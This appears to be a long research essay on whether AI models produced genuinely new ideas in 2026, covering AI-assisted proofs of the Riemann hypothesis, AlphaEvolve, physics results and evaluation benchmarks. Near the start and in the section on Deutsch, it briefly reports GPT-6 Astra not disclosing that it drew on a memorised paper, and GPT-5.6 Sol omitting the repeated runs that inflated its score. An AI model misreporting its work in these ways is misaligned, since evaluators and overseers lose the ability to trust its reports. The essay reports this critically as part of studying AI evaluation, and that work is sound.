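Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised it. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Its score therefore doesn't show whether it could have invented the method. Any test based on a published discovery has this problem, because the paper ends up in the training data of later models. Researchers then need a new discovery to test each generation of models, which makes it hard to tell whether models are becoming more inventive or have just been trained on more information.

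The low scores of Sol and Fable 5 don't show that they lacked ideas, or at least not that this was their only problem. The newer Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments, and Fable 5 failed to match the original result even when the researchers gave it the paper. A model that can't make a method work when it knows the idea may fail to invent it partly because of poor execution. The test also covers just one invention, which Sol and Fable 5 might have found unusually difficult.

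### What the verifier leaves to people

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve also shaped its search by choosing how to score its attempts. In one problem, they wanted as many cylinders as possible to touch one another. They based the score on the distances between the cylinders rather than the more obvious count of touching cylinders. A count gives no credit for near misses, so it doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. Scoring by distance made the search faster and more successful.

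Advice from researchers also improved AlphaEvolve's results. A Nikodym set is a set of grid points such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. For a grid of *q* by *q* points, where *q* is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve first found sets that leave out on the order of *q* log *q* points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a Nikodym set can leave out about *q* to the power 1.5. When *q* is 10,201, that is roughly a million points instead of a hundred thousand. With no other help, AlphaEvolve immediately found much better sets, and it eventually matched the known result.

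So knowing that a better answer exists can help a great deal. The AI company Prime Intellect gives its research agents the same advantage. The agents have to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, starting from a method that takes 3,290 steps. The latest record claim is 2,600 steps. In 1907, Einstein had no assurance that a better answer existed, because another planet might have been enough to explain Mercury's orbit.

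Human judgement also improved on what the search produced. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and got a better result than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. They found that experts in a subject always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users.

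Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach but needed the right combination of standard ideas. They say it is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight. They wrote this in November 2025, and it may not hold for systems built on later language models. In their own experiments, a stronger model usually made better suggestions, and a cheap one never found the most elaborate Nikodym sets.

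A better language model would still need a good verifier. A verifier can reject thousands of false candidates without taking up anyone's time, so even a generator that is right once in ten thousand attempts becomes useful. But a verifier can only select for something that a person has defined, such as the size of a set or the loss of a network, and nobody has defined a good explanation precisely enough to test for it automatically. In 1543, a score for predicting the planets' positions would have favoured Ptolemy over Copernicus, and someone would have had to argue that the score was the wrong test.

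## Did the mathematical proofs of 2026 need new concepts?

Mathematicians can write a proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages. This makes it unlikely that one bug would cause every version to accept an invalid proof, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. But the kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, so anyone who wants to know whether an AI's proof contains a new idea has to examine the proof itself.

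*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Many AI results came out on 6 October, when OpenAI published about 700 papers by an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computation.

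Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI does more than find counterexamples, which can take more searching than thinking. It has found some, though. In July, Anthropic's top model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebraic geometry.

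These figures are weak evidence about what the proofs contain. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude metric. It's an even cruder measure of new concepts, because someone had already stated every problem on such a list in the concepts of the time.

### What mathematicians expected

The Riemann hypothesis is the best case to examine because mathematicians had said beforehand what they thought a proof would require. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao told Patel in March that it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. In October, five weeks before the proof came, he still thought the problem needed something beyond current AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

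The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula predicts 78,628, so it is off by 130. How far off it can be for larger numbers depends on the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. A zero is a value of *s* at which the function equals 0. If a zero has real part β, it can make the formula wrong by roughly x^β when someone counts the primes up to *x*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that β is exactly 1/2 for every zero, apart from some harmless ones. There are about 2 × 10^18 primes up to 10^20. If Riemann was right, the formula is off by at most about 10^10 there. A zero with β = 0.9 could in principle make it off by 10^18, nearly half the total.

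Until October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with β as close to 1 as you like. One of OpenAI's 6 October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that a strip next to β = 1 contains no zeros. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted by thezvi, wrote that a human who had done this would instantly get a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

Yet the proof seems to consist largely of familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in an article carried by Hindustan Times that it uses many things people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. In Boden's terms, this is combination, though of a very high order.

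Keating mentions courage, which a mathematician needs because pursuing an unpromising combination risks years of work. A model can try one in an afternoon, so having little at stake may help it explore such ideas. This is nearly the opposite of Balani and Panda's view that models can't make conceptual leaps because errors have no consequences for them.

### Who did what

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code he had produced with Claude. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for a wider family of functions. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the original hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted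 it.

Alpöge described the division of labour in a four-page note. He chose the approach, which descends from an argument that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov had proved a relative of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns how many solutions certain equations have in finite number systems. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero there many times over. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, and a zero that occurs *m* times counts *m* times. If there are *N* solutions, then

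N × m ≤ D, and so N ≤ D/m

For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a 50-fold zero at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions. A repeated zero is also a zero of the derivative, so differentiating can detect it. Both (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are zero at x = 3. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so it was hard to see what could replace repeated zeros in a proof about primes.

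Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation for the primes. This led them to the theta lift, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another. They chained many lifts together so that each could take the place of one repetition of a zero. Alpöge singles out the length of the chain as Claude's contribution. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested √X lifts, so a sum up to one million would take a thousand lifts.

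Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he wrote, "And yet, what else could it be?", which is very close to what Deutsch means by "hard to vary".

He says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits he has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, which the later parts depend on. His account of those parts paraphrases a summary by Claude, and he warns that it "might make zero sense".

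Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or his computing budget, so outsiders can't tell exactly who did what. Thomas's warning about "borrowed intelligence" applies to the choice of approach, which Alpöge had been preparing for since he was a student. It applies much less to the steps that surprised him, because Claude can't have borrowed those from him.

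### What is in the proof

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument onto the Lean code. The proof works with combinations of sums like this one:

G(x) = Σ Λ(n) × (x/n − 1) − x log x + 1.577x

Here *n* runs over the whole numbers up to *x*, and Λ(n) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p* and zero otherwise. At *x* = 1 million, the sum over *n* is about 12.2 million. The other two terms cancel nearly all of it, and if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the remainder G(x) is less than 50. The proof has three parts:

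1. The chains of theta lifts show that the combined sums stay below roughly √x throughout certain ranges of *x*. There are such ranges however far out one goes.
2. A zero with β above 1/2 would push the sums over this limit somewhere in a late enough range. So there is no such zero.
3. The relevant zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across β = 1/2, so there are none below 1/2 either.

The second and third parts are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. According to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with their limited size. For example, a whole number that can be divided by 2 ten times is a multiple of 1,024, so if it is also non-negative and smaller than 1,024, it must be zero.

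The tools for the first part include theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, all established parts of number theory. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. He was comparing the two proofs, which does not imply that the ingredients are new to mathematics. James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, said in the same article that it was too early to tell how much of the proof is a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

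In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covers 12 fields, by a measure that accounts for how evenly the steps are spread. When one of its steps uses another, the two belong to different fields 29% of the time. Both figures are higher than in the other four proofs, which include Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

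The map is rough, because Zador's program assigned steps to fields partly by file name. He also doesn't say which version of the code he mapped, and Alpöge has admitted that the original "is full of garbage", so some of the breadth could come from detours. Still, the map fits the other accounts. On present evidence, the second half of Tao's forecast was right, since the proof connects areas in a new way, but the first half was unnecessary because mathematicians already had the tools.

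Mathematicians are working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. If it is correct, the two proofs can be compared, and any ideas they share would be good candidates for what the problem requires.

### Can a proof need a concept?

In one sense, no proof needs a new concept, because a definition is an abbreviation. Replacing "prime" with "whole number greater than 1 divisible only by 1 and itself" throughout a proof leaves it valid. But expanding every definition soon makes the text enormous. In a chain of six definitions that each use the previous term ten times, the last one stands for a million copies of the original term.

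So mathematicians need concepts to find and follow proofs. Some philosophers would say that concepts do more than this. *Epistemic Value of Proof* belongs to a tradition that denies that ordinary proofs are just abbreviated formal proofs, partly because ordinary proofs seem to contain knowledge of their subject.

The better one can search, the more one can do without a new concept. Zador compares Claude to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than any person could. A system that can draw on the literature of every field might prove a theorem with a long argument from existing ideas, where people would have had to invent a concept to shorten the argument. Tao's forecast could then have been reasonable about human mathematicians but wrong about the problem.

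This makes proofs of famous theorems weaker evidence of conceptual leaps than they seem. It also weakens the case of critics who dismiss AI proofs as recombination. If recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, it can do far more than these critics usually assume, and we know less about which problems it can't solve. Zahavy exempted mathematics from his argument that models can't jump, so these results don't contradict him.

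A useful idea also works on problems it wasn't designed for, and there are some signs of this. In May, an OpenAI model refuted the Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the core technique to refute another major conjecture. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge and Claude's method to the zeta functions of many other number systems, though the extension relies on three results that its Lean code assumes without proof.

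### A proof that nobody can explain

Any three-digit number written twice in a row, such as 123123, is divisible by 13. A computer can prove this by trying all 900 cases. Another proof is that writing the number twice multiplies it by 1,001, which is 7 × 11 × 13. A proof checker would accept either argument, but only the second explains why the result is divisible by 13, and it also shows that the result is always divisible by 7 and 11. So only some proofs are explanations in Deutsch's sense.

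At first, no one found the original Riemann proof explanatory. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

The original code also seems to be a poor explanation by Deutsch's standard. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, with 99.6% less code. Most of the original's details therefore played no role, though some of the saving may come from tidier programming.

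People are now trying to put the proof into ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and other models, but it derives the hypothesis from 13 statements that it doesn't fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. Both therefore make the end of the argument clearer than the hard part at the beginning. AI wrote much of two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

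Much of the press also reported that Claude had written the proof out in more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that Alpöge later said this was a joke, so the page count is no evidence of how well Claude explains its work.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result drew the same complaint. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow can break down. In September, OpenAI released a proof that a suitable outside force can make the fluid's speed become infinite in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. Nearly a month later, mathematicians still didn't know whether the proof added anything to their understanding. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down without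 any outside force.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that a proof must be shareable, intelligible and a source of understanding for people. By this definition, Alpöge and Claude's code was not a proof when he released it. But the Riemann hypothesis is true regardless of what we call the code, and mathematicians can now rely on hundreds of results that assumed it. De Toffoli and Duede's definition works better as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof. Tao similarly urges his colleagues to spend less effort on being first and more on giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

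Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge by comparing the work to finding the book with the proof in a library of every possible book and taking it off the shelf. He borrowed the comparison from the mathematician Daniel Litt. Hindustan Times reports that Calegari did not regard this as writing the book in the traditional sense. The comparison is a little unfair to Alpöge, since it applies to everyone who has ever written a proof.

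Claude gave a reason for its suggestion about the length of the chain, that each lift imitates one repetition of a zero, and Alpöge found the reason compelling as soon as he saw it. This is only a small piece of an explanation, and we know of it only from Alpöge's account. A follower of Deutsch could still say that Claude supplied a fact and left the explaining to people, and that may be true of the proof as a whole. But our failure to understand the code doesn't show that no explanation guided the search.

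### Lamzouri's better proof

In late July, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. It tried more than 600 approaches and failed. It then tried the easier problem of proving that a large share of the zeros lie on Riemann's line. The record had stood at about 40% since 1989, and Claude raised it to 67.25%. This does not bring a proof of the full hypothesis closer, because a single zero off the line would refute it.

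Anthropic's record of the attempt describes a 54-hour session in which one copy of Claude did almost no mathematics itself but sent written instructions to other copies, usually with its forecast of the outcome. It also told them to try their arguments on a case where the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail, such as the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which resembles the zeta function but has zeros off the critical line. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for that function must contain a mistake. Number theorists have long used this check, but it is much closer to criticism in Popper's sense than AlphaEvolve's fixed score is, because it tests the reasoning itself and can expose an error before anyone has a complete proof.

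Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, gave up on Claude's paper after a couple of hours. He told Live Science (*'This is what happened with Claude and me'*) that there was something in it, but it was too complicated and "not human". He instead read the earlier papers Claude had drawn on, and realised that an extra constraint on the equations would make much of the complicated mathematics unnecessary. His proof gives the same 67.25% far more simply. It also shows that at most 11% of the zeros are both off the line and repeated, which Claude had not proved.

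Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for work in related areas, said that Claude's proof contained new ideas that engage more directly with the problem, and Lamzouri says that Claude inspired his way of looking at it. So Claude seems to have contributed an idea as well as calculation. The idea seems to have been new and useful but badly expressed, and Lamzouri turned it into something closer to an explanation, with more reach. Mathematicians often do this for each other's work, so this episode doesn't show that only people can do it.

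### How can anyone tell that an idea is new?

One earlier paper containing an idea is enough to refute the claim that the idea is new, but no search of the literature can fully establish that claim. Lean doesn't help, because it checks whether an argument is valid, not who thought of it first.

Even a problem listed as open may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a list of problems that Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years before the list was updated. GPT-5's supposed breakthroughs of October 2025 were also old solutions that the list had missed.

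Unpublished work is harder to trace. After OpenAI's October release, a critic asked in the blog post *Slopocalypse* whether the model was getting proofs from its access to mathematicians' private work. The post doesn't establish that it was, but outsiders can't rule it out without access to the training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company published its agents' internal reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems it said they had solved.

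The Yang–Mills result shows that a proof can be correct and important and still rely more on earlier work than its presentation suggests. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the quantum version of the theory, without matter, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, proving that the theory has a "mass gap", was still open in late November.

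A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. The dispute is partly about etiquette, but it also affects how we judge the model. If people had already supplied the main ideas, the model's achievement was to complete their programme, which is impressive but weak evidence of conceptual invention. Readers who saw only the theorem and the machine check would have overestimated how much of the thinking was new.

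For the Riemann hypothesis, researchers can at least separate some of the new material from the old. The complete argument is new, because no published proof existed for Claude to copy. Rubinstein's guide shows how much of the material is old by including a census of the published results that the Lean code uses. But the census lists theorems, and an idea like letting √X theta lifts stand in for a repeated zero may appear in an earlier paper only as a passing remark, or not at all. If it does appear, specialists in automorphic forms are most likely to recognise it.

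## Has a model explained anything new about nature, and who chose the problem?

Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't depend on what the universe is like, so a proof of it would explain nothing about nature. Solving quantum gravity would. On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Deutsch whether it would count as general intelligence if GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, as SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports.

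### Why the story matters to Deutsch

Deutsch says people's stories are how we know they are general intelligences. In a comment quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not turning them into actions the way a chatbot turns prompts into output. He says science likewise starts when someone sees a problem.

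Deutsch had argued earlier that nobody can tell from a program's output how much of the knowledge in it was created by the program. The story would help with this difficulty too. If a model's story is that a certain inconsistency bothered it, and that it gave up two approaches before a third worked, testers can look for those steps in the record of its work.

They would have to look, because a story can be false. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up for Epoch AI, for example, omitted the repeated runs that had inflated its score. People's stories are not very reliable either. Kekulé first publicly described his snake dream 25 years after he published the ring structure of benzene, and nobody could check the story.

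Altman made his own test harder to run by naming quantum gravity in public. The conversation is now on the internet, so a future model may choose the problem because its training data included the idea that solving it would impress Deutsch.

It would also be hard to establish that a model had solved quantum gravity. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that people have already built sophisticated candidates, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity. No experimental evidence favours one of these theories over the others. Physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong at energies roughly a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider. A model could therefore write down the right theory long before anyone knew it was right.

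### A formula for gluons

The first widely publicised physics result from a language model came in February 2026 and concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists find the probability that gluons will scatter in a certain way by calculating a complex number called an amplitude and squaring its magnitude. A gluon's helicity is positive if its spin points along its direction of motion and negative if it points the opposite way. According to textbook arguments, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if exactly one gluon has negative helicity.

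Four physicists, among them Andrew Strominger of Harvard, had found that these arguments fail when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. They worked out the amplitude by hand for small numbers of gluons and got long, messy expressions. The physicist Matt von Hippel writes in 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026) that GPT-5.2 Pro then found a special case in which the expressions become simple, and guessed a formula for any number of gluons.

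A much easier problem illustrates this kind of guess. The sums 1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so you might guess that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². To prove it, you would still need an argument that covers every *n*. For the gluons, a more powerful model inside OpenAI produced that argument after about 12 hours. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that the model used a technique the human authors didn't know. They spent a week checking the work by hand.

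The models made a conjecture and proved it, but Strominger had carefully chosen the problem. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that he wanted one that he and his collaborators had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. He said afterwards that they might have found a clever trick the next day, or never. Von Hippel compares the models' part to that of a student who joins senior researchers after they have noticed something odd and done the first calculations. He also complains that the paper gives too little detail about the AI's role for readers to judge how impressive it was.

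The result corrects a belief about what an existing theory implies, rather than giving a new account of nature. The special alignment is possible only if the momenta are complex numbers or spacetime has two dimensions of time, so no collider will ever produce it.

The team then asked ChatGPT to repeat the research for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and it produced 110 pages. The model did more of the work this time, but the prompt still specified what to look for and included a finished example to follow.

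Claude had some say in the choice of a later problem. Von Hippel had challenged AI companies to carry out one of the giant calculations in his old field, and people at Anthropic asked Claude which problem it was most likely to be able to solve, rather than which was worth solving. Claude then calculated how six particles scatter in a simplified relative of the gluon theory, to the ninth level of correction, for one to two thousand dollars. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a longtime critic of string theory, writes in *Some HEP-TH News* that the calculation apparently used known methods.

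### Fifty problems and one failure

Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, wanted to know how models would do on calculations that were not on the internet. He and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished results from experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring fields would take considerably longer.

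One problem is to find when information starts to come out of a certain kind of evaporating black hole in four dimensions. A solver has to find an earlier paper about the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations, and write a program that still works at the endpoints, where the equations are ill-behaved. Raju, who had helped write the earlier paper, needed about a day to solve it.

GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right. Tuổi Trẻ's *AI giải đúng 49/50 bài toán, còn khiến chuyên gia vật lý phải sửa đáp án* gives the cost as $2.33 per problem. Astra still solved 46 without internet access.

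Astra first scored just under 90%. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) recounts that Raju's team gave it the experts' solutions to the problems it had been marked wrong on and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra answered that the experts had made the mistakes, and it was right in all but one case. This is real criticism, which AlphaEvolve can't do, and it was harder because the question assumed that Astra was at fault.

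The results are new, but Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with known techniques. They say physicists must first construct theories of the physical world, ask the right questions about those theories, and turn the questions into something they can calculate. All of this had already been done for Raju's problems.

The problem that Astra missed is the most relevant one here. Solvers get a curve and must find an equation that would produce it, which reverses the usual order of work. The answer requires a broader idea of what a differential equation is. Raju's team admits that it was something of a trick question, but compares it to a familiar situation in science, where someone has to infer a law from data and may need to rethink an assumption. A single trick question is weak evidence, but this was the only problem in the set that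 required a wider concept and the only one that all five AI systems in the study failed.

### Putting the Standard Model on a grid

The Standard Model, which describes all the known particles and every force except gravity, has passed a great many experimental tests, but physicists don't have a complete mathematical definition of it. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) offers a candidate definition.

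A common way to define such a theory is to replace continuous spacetime by a grid, or lattice, whose points are a distance *a* apart. In the equation for a particle like the electron, the momentum *p* along each direction then becomes

sin(ap) / a

When *p* is small this is almost equal to *p*, as it should be. But the sine is also zero at p = π/a, so the grid contains an unwanted second particle. With two possibilities in each of four directions, there are 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one. The physicist Kenneth Wilson got rid of the extra ones by adding the term

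(1 − cos(ap)) / a

which is zero at p = 0 but 2/a at p = π/a. The extra particles become so heavy on a fine grid that they no longer matter. Unfortunately, Wilson's term also mixes left-handed and right-handed particles, which the weak nuclear force treats differently.

Later physicists found a way to keep the two apart, but it leaves undetermined a phase, a kind of angle, that they must choose consistently for every possible state of the force fields. Martin Lüscher showed how to do this for the simplest type of force, to which electromagnetism belongs. His method gradually shrinks the field to zero. For the other forces, shrinking the potential can make the field too strong for the method to work, because the field strength has one part that is proportional to the potential and another that is proportional to its square. If the two parts are 5 and −5, for example, halving the potential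 changes them to 2.5 and −1.25, and the total rises from 0 to 1.25.

Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who also works at OpenAI, proposed comparing the particles on finer and finer grids instead. He says GPT-6 Astra was essential. The strategy changed over several rounds of discussion with Astra and outside experts, and Astra led the final proof. According to Sky News Arabia, it also suggested another way to handle quantities that come out infinite.

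Astra influenced the method here more than GPT-5.2 did in the gluon work. But Craig chose the problem and the first approach, and both belong to a research programme that Lüscher began decades earlier. If the construction proves correct, physicists will understand their best theory more exactly, but they still won't know why the world contains these particles and forces.

### A preprint on quantum gravity

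On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted a paper on the problem Altman had named. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. He developed the theory over several months with GPT-6 Astra, which processed about 400 million tokens.

The usual approach starts with a fixed spacetime and treats gravity as small ripples on it. Calculations then give infinities that physicists can't remove in the normal way. Chandrasekaran starts instead with a limited region called a causal diamond. If two flashes of light go off one after the other, the diamond between them is everywhere that a signal from the first could reach and from which a signal could still reach the second. He solves some of Einstein's equations on the diamond's boundary, where light rays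 travel, which leaves a set of quantities that can vary freely. He turns these into quantum quantities, then joins neighbouring diamonds by adding up all possible states of the boundary they share.

He reports that these sums are finite. In one case, the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, he gets a finite formula even though the standard method gives infinity. An ordinary sum can behave in the same way. If you add up

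1 / (k + 0.01k²)

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total approaches about 5.19. If you first drop the term with 0.01 because it looks small, you are left with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. In this comparison, 0.01 plays the part of the strength of gravity. The infinity comes from the approximation.

Chandrasekaran also recovers the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, a quarter of its horizon's area in natural units, along with a known correction. At low energies he recovers Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections. These are sensible checks, but they only show agreement with what theorists already believed, and nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

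Several physicists responded within days, and Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki" odnaleziony* collects some of their reactions. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer found no testable hypotheses in it and much overlap with existing work.

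The Russian technology site iXBT summarises a more detailed critique, which appears to be Oppenheim's. General relativity doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and any quantum version of it should keep this property. The critic says Chandrasekaran assumes the property as an axiom without showing that a consistent theory can have it. The critic also finds circularity in Chandrasekaran's argument that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent states. The proof seems to assume that a certain sum over those states is finite, which is close to what it has to establish.

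The critic had Claude agents compare the paper with 21 known open questions about this approach. By their count, it solves one minor question, avoids seven, assumes the answer to six and doesn't address the other seven. The critic hasn't checked every detail of this count. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, notes that Oppenheim defends a rival theory of gravity, but the argument is circular regardless. Xataka also points out that one step about the existence of states relies on reasoning described as heuristic in a footnote to the paper.

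Under his post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit called the paper worthless without examining the details and asked, "Why waste any time on this?" He argued that a machine-checked proof guarantees that a long AI-written text contains something of value, but physics has no such check, and he has seen thousands of similar claims fail. That is a fair way for a busy person to decide what to read, but it doesn't show whether this paper is right. One of his readers objected that the paper's introduction explains the ideas clearly.

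The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was friendlier to the paper, which he thinks contains work that would have taken years before AI. He also suspects that the paper would have attracted less excitement and hostility if AI hadn't been involved, and he suggests waiting to see what the next 400 million tokens produce.

### How the preprint compares with the test

Altman's test requires a solution, and it's far from clear that this is one. Even if every calculation is correct, the theory leaves out matter and so far predicts nothing measurable.

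The test also requires the model to have chosen the problem. In October, Chandrasekaran had described how he divides the work in another project, on what happens to information that falls into a black hole. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that the scientist picks the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while the AI agents calculate, explore other approaches and go over the arguments repeatedly. If he worked in the same way on quantum gravity, he made the most important choices. The history of the approach also suggests this, since he co-wrote a paper on gravity at boundaries made of light rays in 2018, before any language model could have helped him.

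So Chandrasekaran is the one who can explain how this theory was developed. Astra may have had good ideas during those months, as Claude did during the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

### Scientific taste

Raju thinks current models lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth studying. His team also found that the models struggle to switch methods when one isn't working. Both judgements come from experience, and *TheoPhysEval* didn't measure either ability.

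John Sous of Yale makes a similar distinction. He and his colleagues reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests and found that only 12 contained a real physics mistake. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, he predicts that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he says interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, which he calls a "very artistic" process.

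Taste in choosing problems is difficult to test because a test normally supplies the question. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) criticizes benchmarks that ask AI agents to work from published papers, because those papers already fix the question and much of the route to the answer. But its own tasks come from projects that working physicists have carried out, so those physicists chose the questions.

A smaller kind of judgement, choosing what to try next, is easier to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. *TasteVal* compared the results with the best human attempt at each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, so it would need about 100 hours of it to make the same progress as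 the best expert made with 230. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is strong evidence that models do more than carry out instructions. An experiment is worth running if its result could change what you do next, so picking such experiments better than experts do requires some ability to identify missing information. But Jaffe and Sherburn had already decided what counted as progress.

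Kirgis and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a few months earlier. Their agents did all the engineering for two studies of unpublished research questions, but the people who had originally worked on those questions rejected both studies.

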